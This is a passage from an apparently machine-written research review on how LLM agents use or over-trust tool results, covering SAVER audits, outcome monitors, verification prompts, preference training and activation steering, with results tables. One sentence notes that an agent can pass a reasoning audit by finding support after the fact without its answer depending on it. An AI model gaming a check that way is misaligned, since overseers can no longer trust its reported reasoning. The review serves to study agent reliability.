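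CIPO, CARE-3D and DeFacto hide evidence rather than replacing it with evidence for another answer. Training with the paired reward described at the start of this section would replace it, but someone would have to build and check a flip for every training question, and Zhang and Li managed to do that for only 18 questions.

### Checking before acting

Changing the software around a model is cheaper than retraining it. Earlier work by Ríos-García and colleagues suggests that a good start helps, but they had to copy nearly all the steps from a successful run, and a new task has no such run to copy.

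Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, make the agent audit its reasoning before it acts. Their system, SAVER, works in this order:

1. The model writes four lines of reasoning under different instructions, such as starting from assumptions or starting from evidence.
2. The software selects two that differ in structure, so that both are less likely to share the same mistake.
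3. The model checks each step for six kinds of flaw, including missing assumptions, circular arguments and conclusions that the evidence doesn't support.
4. It repairs only the flawed steps and checks again, for up to ten rounds.

In one example, the agent had to give an arena's seating capacity. It first guessed 3,700 from the usual size of such arenas. The audit flagged the guess, and the repair replaced it with a figure from a sentence the agent had retrieved.

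The table shows results for LLaMA-3.1-8B on HotpotQA. In the debate condition, several copies of the model discuss the answer.

| Method | Flaws per line of reasoning | Reasoning without flaws | Exactly right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 1.98 | 24.9% | 38.3% |
| Debate | 1.33 | 36.7% | 43.1% |
| SAVER without repairs | 1.56 | 33.7% | 44.0% |
| SAVER | 0.37 | 81.4% | 43.7% |

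Repairing the reasoning greatly reduced the number of flaws counted in it but hardly changed accuracy. The same kind of audit was used to count the flaws and guide the repairs, so a large reduction is expected. Yuan and colleagues did not edit any evidence to check whether the answers would change. An agent that remembers the answer can pass the audit by finding a supporting sentence afterwards, even if its answer doesn't depend on that sentence. The audit also requires several times as many model calls as a single line of reasoning, which may be hard to justify for simple tasks.

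SAVER might also catch errors like those in Mouseli and Moayedi's file task, but only if the model, during the audit, correctly worked out the lock states it had just gotten wrong.

### Attaching a warning to a suspect result

In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) have an ordinary program, rather than the agent, check tool results. The program learns rules from earlier fault-free runs, for example that a price is always positive. When a result breaks a rule, the program passes it to the agent unchanged, with a note that names the problem and lists other tools the agent could use. The agent may ignore the note.

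The test used 80 difficult tasks with silently wrong tool results. Four models completed 35 of 320 runs (10.9%) without the notes and 90 (28.1%) with them. When runs were matched by task and model, 62 failed without the notes and succeeded with them, while 7 did the reverse. A fifth model completed 5 of the 80 tasks without the notes and 20 with them. The prompt already told the models to inspect unexpected results, and the notes still helped when two of the models were allowed to reason for longer.

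This experiment does measure dependence on an observation, because the note is part of what the agent receives and the comparison adds or removes only the note. The useful part of the note was its list of tools. In a further test, a note without the list did no better than no note, and restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 percentage points. The agents may have needed something else to try more than they needed a reason for doubt. With the list included, a general warning seemed to work about as well as a precise diagnosis, though the test could have missed differences smaller than about 18 points.

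How much the notes help depends on the fault. In simulated customer service for a shop, notes about impossible order statuses raised one model's completed tasks from 6 to 20 out of 50, while notes about payments that did not add up left its total unchanged at 35 out of 50. In a third environment, the agents mostly succeeded despite the faults, and the notes made no net difference.

The notes added about 7% to the running cost. A second model that reviewed each action before the agent took it added 498% and helped less. But the monitor can only find faults that its rules cover. It detected about 46% of the faults that someone who had not seen the rules modelled on real incidents. It caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values such as numbers, but only 6 of 27 in plausible text. The notes no longer raised completion on these faults.

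False alarms matter too. On tasks without faults, agents completed 74 of 114 runs with the monitor and 74 without it, but five runs went from failure to success and five the other way. The uncertainty around that zero extends to a loss of 5.26 points, while the benefit on faulty tasks could be as low as 11.25. In that worst case, the monitor pays off only if at least

5.26 / (5.26 + 11.25) ≈ 32%

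of runs contain a fault. With the measured averages, it does no net harm at any rate of faults.

### Making agents less trusting

Most of the methods above make agents rely more on their observations, which is dangerous when an observation is wrong. Yang and colleagues instead studied how to make agents adopt fewer wrong tool results while still making full use of correct ones, so they measured both.

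They first added an instruction to the prompts of six models. COMPARE told the model to compare a result with its own knowledge and the task's constraints. VERIFY told it to check a conflicting result with further tool calls, and DISCLOSE told it to report conflicts to the user. Each cell of the table gives accuracy with correct results, then the share of wrong results adopted, both in per cent. The "sub-agent" is a second language model that summarises documents.

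| Tool | No instruction | COMPARE | VERIFY | DISCLOSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 94.2 / 75.4 | 90.9 / 67.6 | 94.2 / 70.0 | 93.3 / 72.0 |
| Sub-agent | 68.1 / 39.0 | 63.7 / 29.3 | 69.9 / 35.2 | 66.4 / 38.0 |
| Running code | 99.8 / 40.2 | 100.0 / 31.2 | 99.9 / 30.4 | 99.9 / 38.6 |

COMPARE reduced belief in wrong search results the most, but it also made the agents less accurate when the results were right. VERIFY avoided this loss but required extra tool calls. Agents with the VERIFY instruction still adopted 70% of the wrong search results, and further searching can't help much when every later result repeats the error.

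Labels on search results slightly reduced how often agents adopted wrong ones. The six models adopted 75.4% of wrong results with no labels and 70.3% when each result was labeled as having low reliability. Part of this drop may come from the accompanying instruction to consider the labels. With a high-reliability label, the rate was 74.9%, so changing only the label made a difference of 4.6 points. Naming a source such as Reuters or Reddit gave rates between 71.1% and 72.4%, with little sign that the agents trusted one source more than another. Yang and colleagues attached the labels to wrong results, so the comparison doesn't show how often a low-reliability label would make an agent reject a correct one.

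Training worked less well than the prompts. In the next table, the first figure is again accuracy with correct search results, and the second is how often the model adopted wrong ones. "Recovery examples" are successful runs for the model to imitate, including some in which the agent resisted a wrong result. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same wrong result and trains the model to prefer the one that resists it. GRPO rewards right answers whether the search results were correct or wrong.

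| Model | Before training | Recovery examples | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 92.8 / 83.1 | 90.7 / 78.6 | 91.1 / 78.4 | 92.1 / 80.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.5 / 68.8 | 85.6 / 78.6 | 93.8 / 67.4 | 94.7 / 71.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 95.5 / 67.2 | 91.9 / 71.6 | 95.2 / 66.1 | 95.5 / 68.1 |

DPO reduced adoption in all three models, but by less than 5 points, and each model lost some accuracy. Imitation made two of the three models more gullible. GRPO reduced adoption in only one model, even though its reward should have penalized believing wrong results. An outcome reward can't easily teach a model to reject a plausible error when the model has no other way to get the answer. The small scale of the training may also explain the result.

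Yang and colleagues also examined the three models' internal values while they ran code. A simple classifier could use these values to distinguish correct results from wrong ones almost perfectly, even though the models often adopted the wrong ones. The researchers then added the typical difference between the values for correct and wrong results during generation, a technique called *activation steering*. At a low strength, this made Qwen3-30B adopt fewer wrong results and answer more accurately, with no loss when the tool was right. The other two models also adopted fewer wrong results, but their accuracy did not improve correspondingly, so they evidently could reject a wrong result and still not produce the right one. At the highest strength, all three models became less accurate even when the tool was right.

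### What a convincing success would look like

A developer who claims to have fixed observation neglect should first show that the trained agent follows flips more often than before, measured against a rerun baseline. The improvement should extend to tools the agent has never used and to kinds of edit that were not in its training. For example, an agent that practised on swapped genes should also respond when the proportions of cell types change. The agent's answers should be as stable after null edits as they were before training, and it should not adopt wrong results more often on questions it can answer without a tool.

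A flipped result and a wrong result can look identical. As with the tendon file, PAX7 can be the right answer to a question about the data and the wrong answer to one about human biology. Training that always rewards PAX7 would teach the agent to accept whatever a file shows. The training set would need to include either both questions about the same file or independent evidence that shows when the file is wrong, and training would need to reward a different response in each case.

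The table applies these conditions to the methods with detailed results.

| Method | Test with edited observations | New kinds of edit or fault | New tools or settings | Unedited inputs | Belief in bad results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | no, edited reasoning | no test | new household tasks | success rises | no test |
| Pinocchio | yes, 66 scenes | painted hazards, 5 successes against 3 | another country | path error about 4% higher | no test |
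| AgentRobustBench training | error messages, success only | runtime errors, 27% of the gap closed | no separate test | no clear change | no test |
| Fission-GRPO | no, success only | no test | yes, TAU-Bench | slight gain in error-free runs | no test |
| SAVER | no | no test | several question sets | accuracy kept | no test |
| Outcome Monitors | yes, note added or removed | 46% detected, no gain in completion | gains in two of three environments | no net change, some harm | wrong values still spread |
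| VERIFY prompt | yes, wrong results | no training involved | three tools | accuracy kept | falls by 4 to 10 points |

In the fourth condition, most studies measured success on ordinary tasks, which is a weaker check than measuring stability after a null edit. An agent can solve as many tasks as before and still change its answers when someone reorders a file.

The VERIFY prompt has the best record on over-reliance, but no one appears to have tried it on observation neglect. It could make neglect worse, because an agent that double-checks every result that conflicts with its knowledge may find more reasons to keep PECAM1. CIPO has the opposite gap, because its reward encourages the use of evidence and only the scoring of the final answer discourages belief in a bad page. Testing both on Zhang and Li's flipped files and on the doctored searches of Yang and colleagues would show whether either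 one improves an agent's judgement or just reduces one error while increasing the other.
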